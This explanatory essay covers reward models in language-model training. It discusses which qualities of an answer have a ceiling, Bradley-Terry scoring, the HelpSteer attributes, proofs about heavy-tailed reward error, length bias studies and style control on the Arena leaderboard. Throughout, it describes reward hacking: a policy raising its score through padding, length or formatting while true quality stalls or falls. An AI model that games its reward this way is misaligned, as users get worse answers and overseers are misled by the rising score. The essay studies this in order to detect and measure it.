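# Bounded and open-ended qualities in AI responses, and what a rising quality score measures

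## Which qualities of a response have a ceiling

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to write from enormous amounts of text. In further training, a person or a program scores each of the model's answers for quality, and developers adjust the model to raise the scores.

The score stands for overall quality, but only some parts of quality have a clear ceiling. A fully correct answer cannot become more correct, but nobody knows what a maximally insightful answer would look like. If a model's answers have already reached every ceiling and the score keeps rising during training, the increase must come from something else.

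### A question about paracetamol

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the most paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) that an adult can safely take in a day. The US Food and Drug Administration's page *Acetaminophen* gives a maximum of 4,000 mg in 24 hours for anyone aged 12 or over. *Paracetamol for adults*, from Britain's National Health Service, gives the same limit as eight 500 mg tablets.

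A bare answer is "4,000 mg in 24 hours". A cautioned answer gives the same figure and adds that the total includes the paracetamol in cold and flu remedies, and that people who weigh under 50 kg, have liver disease or drink heavily should ask a pharmacist or doctor first. A padded answer adds to the cautioned one praise for the question, a list of brand names under its own heading and a last paragraph that repeats the figure.

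All of them contain the right figure and answer the question, so no rewriting could make one better than another in those respects. Harmlessness is harder to judge. In *Acetaminophen safety*, Harvard Health treats 4,000 mg as the absolute maximum for an average healthy adult and warns that doses close to it could still damage some people's livers. The person asked what was *safe*, so the bare answer arguably falls short. The cautioned answer fixes that, though a strict reader could ask for one more warning (the FDA page also covers rare skin reactions), and then another. Harmlessness seems to have a ceiling here, but people may disagree by a sentence or two about where it is.

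Depth and elegance have no clear ceiling. A writer could explain that the dose limit exists because the body turns part of each dose into a by-product that is toxic to the liver, and an overdose produces it faster than the body can clear it. Someone else could explain the same thing in fewer words or with a better comparison, and it is hard to say when the explanation could no longer be improved.

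A *quality dimension* is any respect in which a response can be better or worse. A *bounded dimension* has a best possible value for a given prompt (the text that the user sends), and no response can exceed it. The correctness of the dose is an example. An *open-ended dimension* is one for which nobody knows a best possible value. The definition deliberately refers to what people know, because the mere existence of a best response doesn't help a developer find out whether there is room left to improve. There are only finitely many texts of 100 words, so any fixed judge must rank some explanation of liver damage first, but nobody can identify that text or recognise it on sight.

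Whether a quality is bounded or open-ended depends on the prompt. Clarity may well be bounded for the dose question, where the bare answer is about as clear as English allows, but open-ended for a request to explain quantum mechanics to a child.

*Saturation* means that responses are at or near the ceiling of a bounded dimension on a given set of prompts. It produces a *plateau*, where the measured value stops rising, but a faulty test or a model that has stopped learning can also produce one.

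### Three things called a ceiling

People use "ceiling" to mean either the limit of a quality on one prompt, as in the dose example, or the limit of what a set of prompts can measure. If a model correctly answers all 500 dose questions in a developer's set, its score on that set can't rise any further. The model could still fail on a new question about a patient who takes several interacting drugs. Adding harder questions makes room for improvement in the score again, without changing what correctness means.

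In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this limit across 60 benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark seems to permit. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that level, they call it stagnation. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error, so the index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, the threshold for high saturation.

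Those 29 benchmarks are not necessarily solved. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of an independent estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. On a test of 10,000 questions, with their default settings, scores of 95% and 93% for the best and fifth-best models give an index of about 0.70, while 50% and 48% give about 0.92. The test therefore looks more saturated when the models get only about half the questions right. The team acknowledges that tightly clustered low scores do not mean a task is solved. They also attribute a plateau on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which some tests rejected working solutions, to the evaluation rather than to a limit of the models.

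The same study found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice benchmarks and those with "open-ended" answers. Open-ended here means only that the model writes its own text, which can still be right or wrong, as with an answer to an arithmetic question.

The remaining ceiling comes from the rating scale. An annotator who marks answers from 0 to 4 can't give more than a 4, however good she thinks an answer is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much such a scale can miss. Annotators for NVIDIA marked the helpfulness of each of two answers from 0 to 4 and then compared the two directly. When the marks were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. That figure includes equal marks at every level of the scale, not just at 4. The annotators also had no option to call two valid answers equally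 good, so some preferences may reflect very small differences. Even so, 45.5% is a large share, and the most likely explanation is that five marks are too few to record the differences annotators see.

A yes-or-no judgement is coarser still. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used a language model to turn annotators' written comments into principles that a response either satisfies or does not. Clarity, accuracy and relevance came up most often. One of their reasons for avoiding a finer scale was that annotators struggle to separate a concise answer from a very concise one. That seems right, but a yes-or-no judgement also gives every answer that counts as clear the same score for clarity, so clarity looks bounded on every prompt. A *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, also has a ceiling if a judge marks each criterion only as met or not met, because no response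 can score higher than one that meets them all, even if it is better.

### From many qualities to one score

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training at issue, needs a *scalar score*, a single number for the overall quality of a response. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that no single objective number represents the value of a piece of generated text. Developers therefore estimate one from judgements. They show annotators a prompt with two answers, ask which is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. To turn the choices into scores, they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that

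P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and outputs the score r. It is usually a language model with a modified last layer. Its developers train it to minimise −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected) across the comparisons, which widens the gap in score between the answers annotators chose and those they rejected.

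The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. For this reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a single score is not a probability that the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues, in *RLBFF*, give the example of a score of −14.5, which a developer can interpret only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. So no value of r means "perfect" in the way that 4 out of 4 is at least meant to.

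r has no upper limit either. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses a definition in which each hidden score can be any real number. Suppose every annotator prefers an answer with the correct 4,000 mg to an otherwise identical answer with 8,000 mg. The correct answer is already as correct as it can be, but raising its score relative to the other still improves the fit slightly. The training loss for this pair is about 0.018 when the correct answer's score is 4 higher and about 0.0003 when it is 8 higher, and the loss never reaches zero.

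Even so, a faithful score could have a ceiling. A reward model that registered only the right dose, an answered question and the absence of harm would give every perfect answer the same r, and further training could not raise the score beyond that. The formula sets no ceiling, so any ceiling has to come from the judgements, and the usual way of collecting them makes that harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the limitations of Bradley-Terry that it has no outcome for "equally good" and that it reduces all quality dimensions to one number. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues made annotators pick a winner, averaged the picks, and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, because these carried little reliable information. The reward model was therefore not trained on these pairs, some of which were presumably two mediocre answers, while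 others may have been two answers with nothing left to fix.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model itself, which researchers in this setting call the *policy*. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, the *KL penalty* (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The policy then maximises the average of

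r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability that the policy now gives the answer and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave it. The number β sets the price. If an answer has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the charge for that answer is about 2.3β.

The penalty exists because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything its annotators compared. But it depends on distance alone, so an increase in useful cautions is penalized exactly as much as an equally large shift towards praise for the question. The penalty can also make the score plateau while the answers are still far from any ceiling of quality, because the score stops rising once the added penalty would outweigh any further gain in reward.

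### Sorting the HelpSteer attributes

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets provide a real list of qualities to which the distinction can be applied. *HelpSteer* (2023) defined five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the same five attributes, collected ratings for 21,362 responses and published the full annotator guidelines.

| Attribute | What a 4 means | Bounded or open-ended? |
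|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Completely accurate, no necessary detail missing | Bounded |
| Coherence | Perfectly clear and self-consistent | Self-consistency bounded, clarity doubtful |
| Helpfulness | Extremely helpful, fully in the spirit of the prompt | Open-ended on many prompts |
| Complexity | Vocabulary of an expert in the field | Neither: a spectrum |
| Verbosity | Particularly long, wordy or detailed | Neither: a spectrum |

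Correctness is the clearest example of a quality with a ceiling, although the guidelines include completeness in it, and the cautions about paracetamol show how much room there is to disagree about what is "necessary". Helpfulness is barely a separate dimension, since the guidelines describe it as the overall quality rating and it correlates with correctness at 0.94 in the data. Its scale stops at 4 even on prompts, such as a request for a story, where helpfulness has no evident limit.

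Complexity and verbosity scores don't run from worse to better. In one worked example in the guidelines, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity, and neither zero is a fault. Vocabulary and length can suit the reader well or badly, and the best level of each plausibly lies somewhere along the scale, at a different point for each prompt. A verbosity score of 4 covers both repetition and rich, insightful detail.

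Coherence shows something like saturation. Its average score rose from 3.30 in *HelpSteer* to 3.64 in *HelpSteer2*, whose answers came from stronger models. Its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while that of correctness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly every answer is coherent, coherence no longer helps much to distinguish good answers from bad ones, and accuracy matters more. That is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because the prompts also changed between the datasets and annotators agreed far less about coherence than about correctness.

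The *HelpSteer2* reward model outputs five numbers, one for each attribute, which its developers combined into a weighted sum. They searched for the weights that made the sum pick the better answer most often on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. For the larger of their two models, the weights were 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. If the model reproduced the annotators' marks exactly, "No" would score 6.00, all from its 4s for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. An equally short answer with the same top marks, but in a specialist's vocabulary, would score 7.88. The extra 1.88 points are for complexity, which doesn't help someone asking a yes-or-no question about a pop song.

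## Why a score that keeps rising must draw on something else

Once answers are close to their ceilings, any large further rise in the score has to come from something else. Written out in full, that argument has five premises:

1. The score is a weighted sum of an answer's qualities and other features, and the weights stay the same during training.
2. Some of those qualities are bounded on the prompts in use, and the ceilings that developers measure are the real ones.
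3. The policy's answers are already at or near those ceilings.
4. The average score on the same prompts keeps rising.
5. Anything else in the score is either a *secondary dimension*, a real but minor quality such as tidy formatting, or a *spurious feature*, which raises the score without making the answer better, as padding does.

Conclusion: most of the further rise comes from secondary dimensions and spurious features.

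Without the fifth premise, the argument shows only that most of the further rise comes from something other than the bounded qualities, which follows almost from arithmetic alone. The fifth premise is needed to make the argument a criticism of training, and it is also the easiest premise to doubt.

### The argument in numbers

Take an invented score:

r = 4 × correctness + 3 × relevance + 3 × safety + 0.5 × length.

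Correctness, relevance and safety run from 0 to 1, and length is the number of words beyond the first 100, divided by 100. A 100-word answer with 0.9 for correctness, 0.9 for relevance and 1 for safety scores 3.6 + 2.7 + 3 = 9.3. A perfect answer of the same length scores 10, so the bounded qualities can add at most 0.7 more.

Now suppose that further training raises the score to 12. The gain is 2.7, and the bounded qualities can account for at most 0.7 of it, or 26%. The other 2 points can only come from length, so the answer must have grown by at least 400 words. In general,

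share of the gain from bounded qualities ≤ remaining room ÷ total gain.

The limit tightens as the score rises, reaching 6.5% at a score of 20. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the share, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

The true share can be much lower than this limit, or even negative. If correctness had dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, the score would have lost 1.6 points, and 860 extra words would still have brought it to 12. A developer who sees only r can't tell this answer from a perfect one with 400 extra words.

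The formula also doesn't require training to max out the bounded qualities first. Raising correctness from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.4 points, the same as writing 80 more words. If the policy learns to write longer answers more easily than it learns medicine, its answers will grow, possibly with padding, while correctness still has plenty of room to improve.

### When part of the score is error

Most reward models don't have a visible list of weights. More generally, the score can be written as V + X, where V is the answer's true quality and X, the error, is everything else in the score. Suppose V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, half of all answers are correct, and X is independent of V. Keeping only the answers that score above a threshold t, and then raising t, is a crude stand-in for training, which makes high-scoring answers more probable.

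A correct answer passes if its error exceeds t − 1, and a wrong one passes if its error exceeds t. Because correct and wrong answers are equally common at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(V = 1 | score > t) = P(X > t − 1) / [P(X > t − 1) + P(X > t)].

If L is the ratio P(X > t − 1) / P(X > t), the chance is L / (1 + L), so it depends only on how much rarer an error above t is than an error above t − 1.

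If X follows a Gaussian (bell curve) distribution with standard deviation 1, P(X > t) is roughly e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π)) for large t. L is then roughly e^(t − 1/2) × t/(t − 1), which grows without limit as t rises, so the chance that a passing answer is correct tends to 1.

If X is exponential with rate 1, P(X > x) = e^(−x) for x ≥ 0. Then L = e^(−(t − 1)) / e^(−t) = e for every t ≥ 1, so the chance stays at 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.73 however high the threshold goes.

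For a heavy tail, let P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1. Then L = t² / (t − 1)² for t ≥ 2. As t rises, L falls towards 1, so the chance falls towards 0.5, the share of correct answers before any selection.

| Threshold t | Gaussian error | Exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 11 | over 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

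V never contributes more than 1 point, so any answer that scores above 11 has an error above 10, and the weaker conclusion holds in all three columns. The error's tail affects whether high-scoring answers are still good. With Gaussian error, nearly all answers with very high scores are correct, even though those scores consist almost entirely of error.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same three-way split for any bounded quality with independent error, but for answers at an exact score instead of answers above a threshold. It applies the result to best-of-N selection, where a developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper explains that, for a given extreme score, each extra point of quality makes the required error one point smaller. If the error follows a bell curve, a slightly smaller error is far more likely than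 a slightly larger one, so high quality is the better explanation for the score. Far out in a heavy tail, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score gives little information about quality.

The split assumes that errors are independent of whether an answer is correct. If the errors are Gaussian but have a standard deviation of 2 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones, only 25% of answers that score above 3 are correct, and only 0.5% of those that score above 5. The scores of wrong answers vary more, so most of the highest-scoring answers are wrong. Gui and colleagues prove that such noise can make best-of-N worse than picking an answer at random.

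They also checked 13 real reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all six on the programming task. With the reward model Starling-7B, the top-scoring program of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random pick. The results on the other four tasks are reassuring, but a policy in training can drift towards answers much rarer than one in 32, and Gui and colleagues prove that no pool of a fixed size can rule out a decline further on.

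### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is supposed to stop that kind of drift. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine whether it can, using the same split of the score into quality and error. An error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. They prove that if such errors make the score heavy-tailed while quality is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero. The average quality of these policies approaches a value no higher than the starting model's.

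With a 1/x² tail, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000, and those answers have an average error of 2,000. A policy that produces them 0.5% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points. Its KL divergence is about 0.005 × log(0.005 / 0.000001), or 0.04. Rarer errors require even less divergence for the same gain. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 in 0.005% of its answers also gains 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0006. If the error were exponential, gaining 10 points from errors above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 10.

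This result does not assume independence, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training would increase both the score and the divergence. The open reward models they examined also looked light-tailed. When they scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for texts with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, with a divergence of about 13.

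They also prove two results about thresholds, both assuming that error and quality are independent. If error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of passing answers approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises. The 1/x² column is an example, because quality that is either 0 or 1 has no tail. If error has a tail lighter than any exponential, average quality rises without limit. The proof requires quality to have no upper bound, so this result can't apply to correctness, but it could apply to an open-ended dimension such as insight, and then the score and the quality would both keep rising.

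Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a reward model's errors don't seem to be independent of true quality. Earlier experiments found that strong optimisation against a reward model lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. They prefer the explanation that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

### When the score leaves something out

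A score can also rise because a quality it doesn't include gets worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective covers only some of them. They assume that more of any attribute is always better for the person, and that all the attributes compete for a limited resource. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could shift a little more of the resource from it to an included attribute and raise its objective further.

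One example is a website that ranks content for its users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the machine's objective includes only revenue and engagement. None of the four values can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, the sum of all four is 16 and the objective is 2. As the machine shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the sum rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The objective rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

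The damage can be worse when an omitted attribute can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total eventually drops below any level you choose if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. One concern in NeurIPS's summary of the paper's peer reviews (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020) was how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

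For a chatbot's answer, the limited resource might be a word limit or the reader's patience. In the padded paracetamol answer, praise and brand names take attention away from the warning about cold remedies. If the reader has plenty of time, the padding may displace nothing, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The model also has no saturation, because more of every attribute always helps. But it does show how padding can do harm. The invented score r has no term for the couple of minutes a reader spends on 400 extra words.

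### Where the premises can fail

*Additivity.* NVIDIA's weighted sum of HelpSteer attributes was additive by construction, at least in its five predicted attributes, but a reward model with a single output doesn't have to be. Suppose the score is correctness × (10 + length), and an answer's correctness rises from 0.9 to 1 while its length rises from 0 to 2. The score rises from 9 to 12. Correctness adds 1 of those 3 points if it improves first and 1.2 if length increases first, so there is no single right share. The simple limit can also be wrong. If length rises to 90 instead, the score reaches 100, and improving correctness last adds 10 points, although it could have added only 1 at the start. Rescaling can also break additivity. For example, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a sigmoid to the score so that the reward can't exceed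 1.

Part of the argument holds without additivity. If every bounded quality is exactly at its ceiling and stays there, any change in the score must come from something else, whatever the formula. If answers are merely near the ceiling, only the percentages no longer hold.

*Fixed weights.* If the weight on correctness in r rises from 4 to 6, the score of the unchanged original answer rises from 9.3 to 11.1. Developers replace reward models with newer ones, so they can't safely compare scores from before and after a replacement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the objective during optimisation so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. They prove that this keeps improving total value under certain conditions, including that the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react.

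The weights may also differ between prompts. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write new criteria for each prompt before it scores the answers. One reason is a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true quality that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them. So no such list is guaranteed to work for every purpose. The proof doesn't show that real quality is like this, because it constructs its own example.

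The limit on correctness applies to the average over a fixed set of prompts. An average correctness of 0.9 over 1,000 prompts could mean that 900 answers are completely right and 100 are completely wrong. Better correctness could then raise the average score by only 0.4 points, but it could raise the score of each wrong answer by 4 points, so the policy would still have something to learn. If developers swap in easier prompts, the average score can rise with no change in the policy.

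The ceiling may belong to a coarse test or rating scale rather than to the quality itself. A reward model trained on direct comparisons, like those NVIDIA's annotators made, could detect improvements that the ratings miss. The score would then keep rising because the answers were still improving in the quality that seemed to have reached its limit. Finer criteria can also allow a saturated measure to rise again.

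The premise that nothing is left but secondary and spurious features seems to me the weakest. It leaves out open-ended qualities that matter, such as a clearer explanation of how an overdose harms the liver. If V stands for correctness alone, that clarity is part of X, along with the praise and the brand names. So the arithmetic can show that X has grown, but not whether the growth is valuable.

Whether a criterion is spurious also depends on the prompts. Gupta and colleagues call a criterion spurious if it has almost no covariance with true quality. They give the example of bullet points, which may go with correct answers in one field but be irrelevant in another, such as abstract mathematical proofs. So a policy could learn a useful habit on one set of prompts and carry it over to another set, where it raises the score without improving the answers.

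### What would count for and against the argument

The rising score is compatible with all of these possibilities, so a developer needs other evidence to choose between them. These observations would help:

- Correctness on an independent and finer test. If it stays flat near its ceiling while the score climbs, the weaker conclusion is probably right. If it climbs too, there was still room.
- The score after controlling for a suspect feature. A developer can compare early and late answers of the same length, or cut the padding from late answers and score them again. If the gain disappears, length was responsible. If most of it remains, length was not the main cause, though some other feature could be.
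- The preferences of people whose judgements did not train the reward model. If they prefer the late answers at equal length, and can point to something like a clearer explanation, an open-ended quality has improved and the fifth premise is false for that case. If they have no preference, the gain was probably secondary or spurious. If they prefer the early answers, it is *reward hacking*, in which the score rises while the intended quality stalls or falls.
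- The timing. If padding grows mainly after correctness levels off, saturation is a plausible cause. If it grows from the first day of training, it was simply an easy way to raise the score, and the ceiling explains little.
- The effect of harder prompts. If adding them makes correctness rise again and padding slow down, that is good evidence that the lack of room was pushing the policy towards padding. If padding continues at the same rate, that counts against saturation as the cause.
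- A score that levels off by itself when the bounded qualities reach their ceilings. This wouldn't contradict the argument, which only concerns scores that keep rising, but it would suggest that the reward model gives little weight to anything else that the policy has learned to change. A strong KL penalty can produce the same plateau, so the developer would have to relax the penalty and see whether the score starts to rise again.

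## Length and formatting in scores learned from human preferences

Comparing answers of equal length is the easiest way to check whether padding is raising a score, because a program can count words without judging them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did this with Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta. The model is now very old, but the design is still useful.

They trained it on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers from technical forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

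### Score gains at equal length

Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). In each band, they subtracted the average score before training from the average score after it. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result is the part of the gain that a shift towards longer answers can't explain.

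Suppose 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1, both before and after training. If the share of 200-token answers rises from 10% to 90%, the average score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the score at each length stays the same.

| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Gain in score | Share of gain at equal length | Same share, stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
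| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

By this measure, length explained 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks, because training more than doubled the average length and left few answers of similar length to compare. With a KL penalty three times as strong, answers averaged only 120 tokens and the gain was much smaller, but length still explained about 85% of it.

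On Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length before this training began, so making them longer could gain little. Singhal and colleagues think this is probably why more of the gain came from other features, though technical questions may also reward those features more. This is almost the reverse of the saturation argument, since length was the quality near its limit.

These percentages are shares of the gain in score, not in quality. If the longer answers were also more informative, some of the gain attributed to length reflected a real improvement in the answers.

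### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and an answer half that long earns 0.5.

OpenAI language models, used as simulated annotators, compared the new answers with those of the starting model. The policies trained on length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while those trained with real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. So training with a formula that only counts tokens worked about as well as training with a reward model built from tens of thousands of preferences.

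The simulated annotators' preference for long answers can't fully explain the length-trained policy's results. When the team sampled eight answers from the starting model for RLCD and kept the longest, these averaged 117 tokens but won only 52% of comparisons. The length-trained policy won 64% with 98 tokens. Without the KL penalty, its answers grew to 163 tokens and won 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, training on length also improved a quality other than length.

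Language-model judges are a weak check on quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

The reward models had learned a much stronger preference for length than the data contained. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the WebGPT labels only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores for eight answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72 on average. The reward model learned little from most pairs of answers. Most of its confident predictions favoured the longer answer, including many that were wrong.

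Balancing the data by length helped on one dataset, Stack. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until preferred answers were longer as often as they were shorter, by similar margins. The reward's correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the 203 it started with, and the simulated annotators chose its answers over the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model agreed with the labels only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance, so it had learned almost nothing once length was no longer useful.

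### Style control on the Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website that ranks models by votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A Bradley-Terry regression then turns the votes into a score for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, adds four style features to the regression:

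P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each β is the strength of a model. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headings and bold text, and the γ terms measure how much each difference affects the vote. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then normalises so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. It is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

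| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

For two equally strong models, a lead of one unit in normalised length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while the same lead in lists raises it to less than 51%. Leaving length out of the regression makes lists look more important, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long. Adding the formatting features barely changes the coefficient for length.

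A coefficient of 0.249 has a modest effect on a single vote, but it was enough to reorder models with similar scores. With all four controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top-ranked version of GPT-4o stayed first. Style therefore explains much of the high rank of some small models, but not GPT-4o's lead.

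### What the regression can't separate

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing votes in which the gap in length between the two answers differs. If voters prefer a longer answer because it contains more useful information, the regression attributes that preference to length too. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a question that needs reasoning, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

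Suppose the bare paracetamol answer has 5 words, the cautioned answer 50 and the padded answer 150. Before normalisation, the difference in length is 0.82 between the cautioned and bare answers, and 0.5 between the padded and cautioned ones, so the correction for length is larger for the useful warnings than for the padding. A model that usually adds such warnings could have its score lowered more by style control than a model that pads its answers.

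The opposite mistake is also possible, because any stylistic feature left out of the regression remains in β, where it looks like substance. A count of headings doesn't measure flattery, for example. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and the emotional tone of answers in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Arena notes the same limitation as before, since a positive tone may go along with a better answer.

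The regression uses only observational data, so a style-controlled score is best read as an estimate of how a model would rank if answers differed less in a few visible ways. A randomised experiment would help, because it could vary an answer's style independently of the model that wrote it. LMSYS proposed such trials of length and formatting in 2024.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a dispute arose over which version of Meta's new Llama 4 the Arena was ranking. Meta had supplied "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, tightened their policies, and promised to add the version that Meta had released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

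The dispute confirms that a developer will tune a model for these votes when a high rank is valuable. It doesn't establish how much of the experimental model's score came from style, and the statement doesn't compare the correctness of the two versions. Tuning for human preference could also have made the model more helpful.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised undisclosed private testing on the Arena and selective reporting of scores. These practices can raise a published score without improving style or substance. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 15 points too high. Adjusting scores for length and headings doesn't correct this error.

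By late October 2026, style control was the default view of the Arena's text ranking, according to a third-party tracker, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. This fits with an exchange on Hugging Face, *Text style control is out of sync*, in which the user andreferretti pointed out that a model in the website's top ten was missing from the style-controlled dataset. A member of the Arena's staff added it and promised to look into automatic updates.

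The default view reduces how much padding helps in the ranking, but it doesn't change the votes. A developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes still has to deal with any preference for length they contain.

### Longer and shorter versions of the same answer

A more direct test is to change the length of an answer and keep its content the same. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, took answers that annotators had preferred and made three versions of each:

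- a much longer version with the same facts, position and topic;
- a short version, which they made by shortening the long one;
- a long version that stays polite and fluent but drifts slightly off the topic.

Making the short version from the long one follows RATE, an earlier method that rewrites answers twice to correct for flaws in the rewriting. Comparing a rewrite directly with the original answer could measure changes in vocabulary or tone as well as length.

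The ordinary reward model, based on Google's Gemma-2-9B, scored the short version higher than the long one only 24.6% of the time on prompts about helpfulness. It scored the on-topic long version higher than the off-topic one 50.0% of the time, no better than chance.

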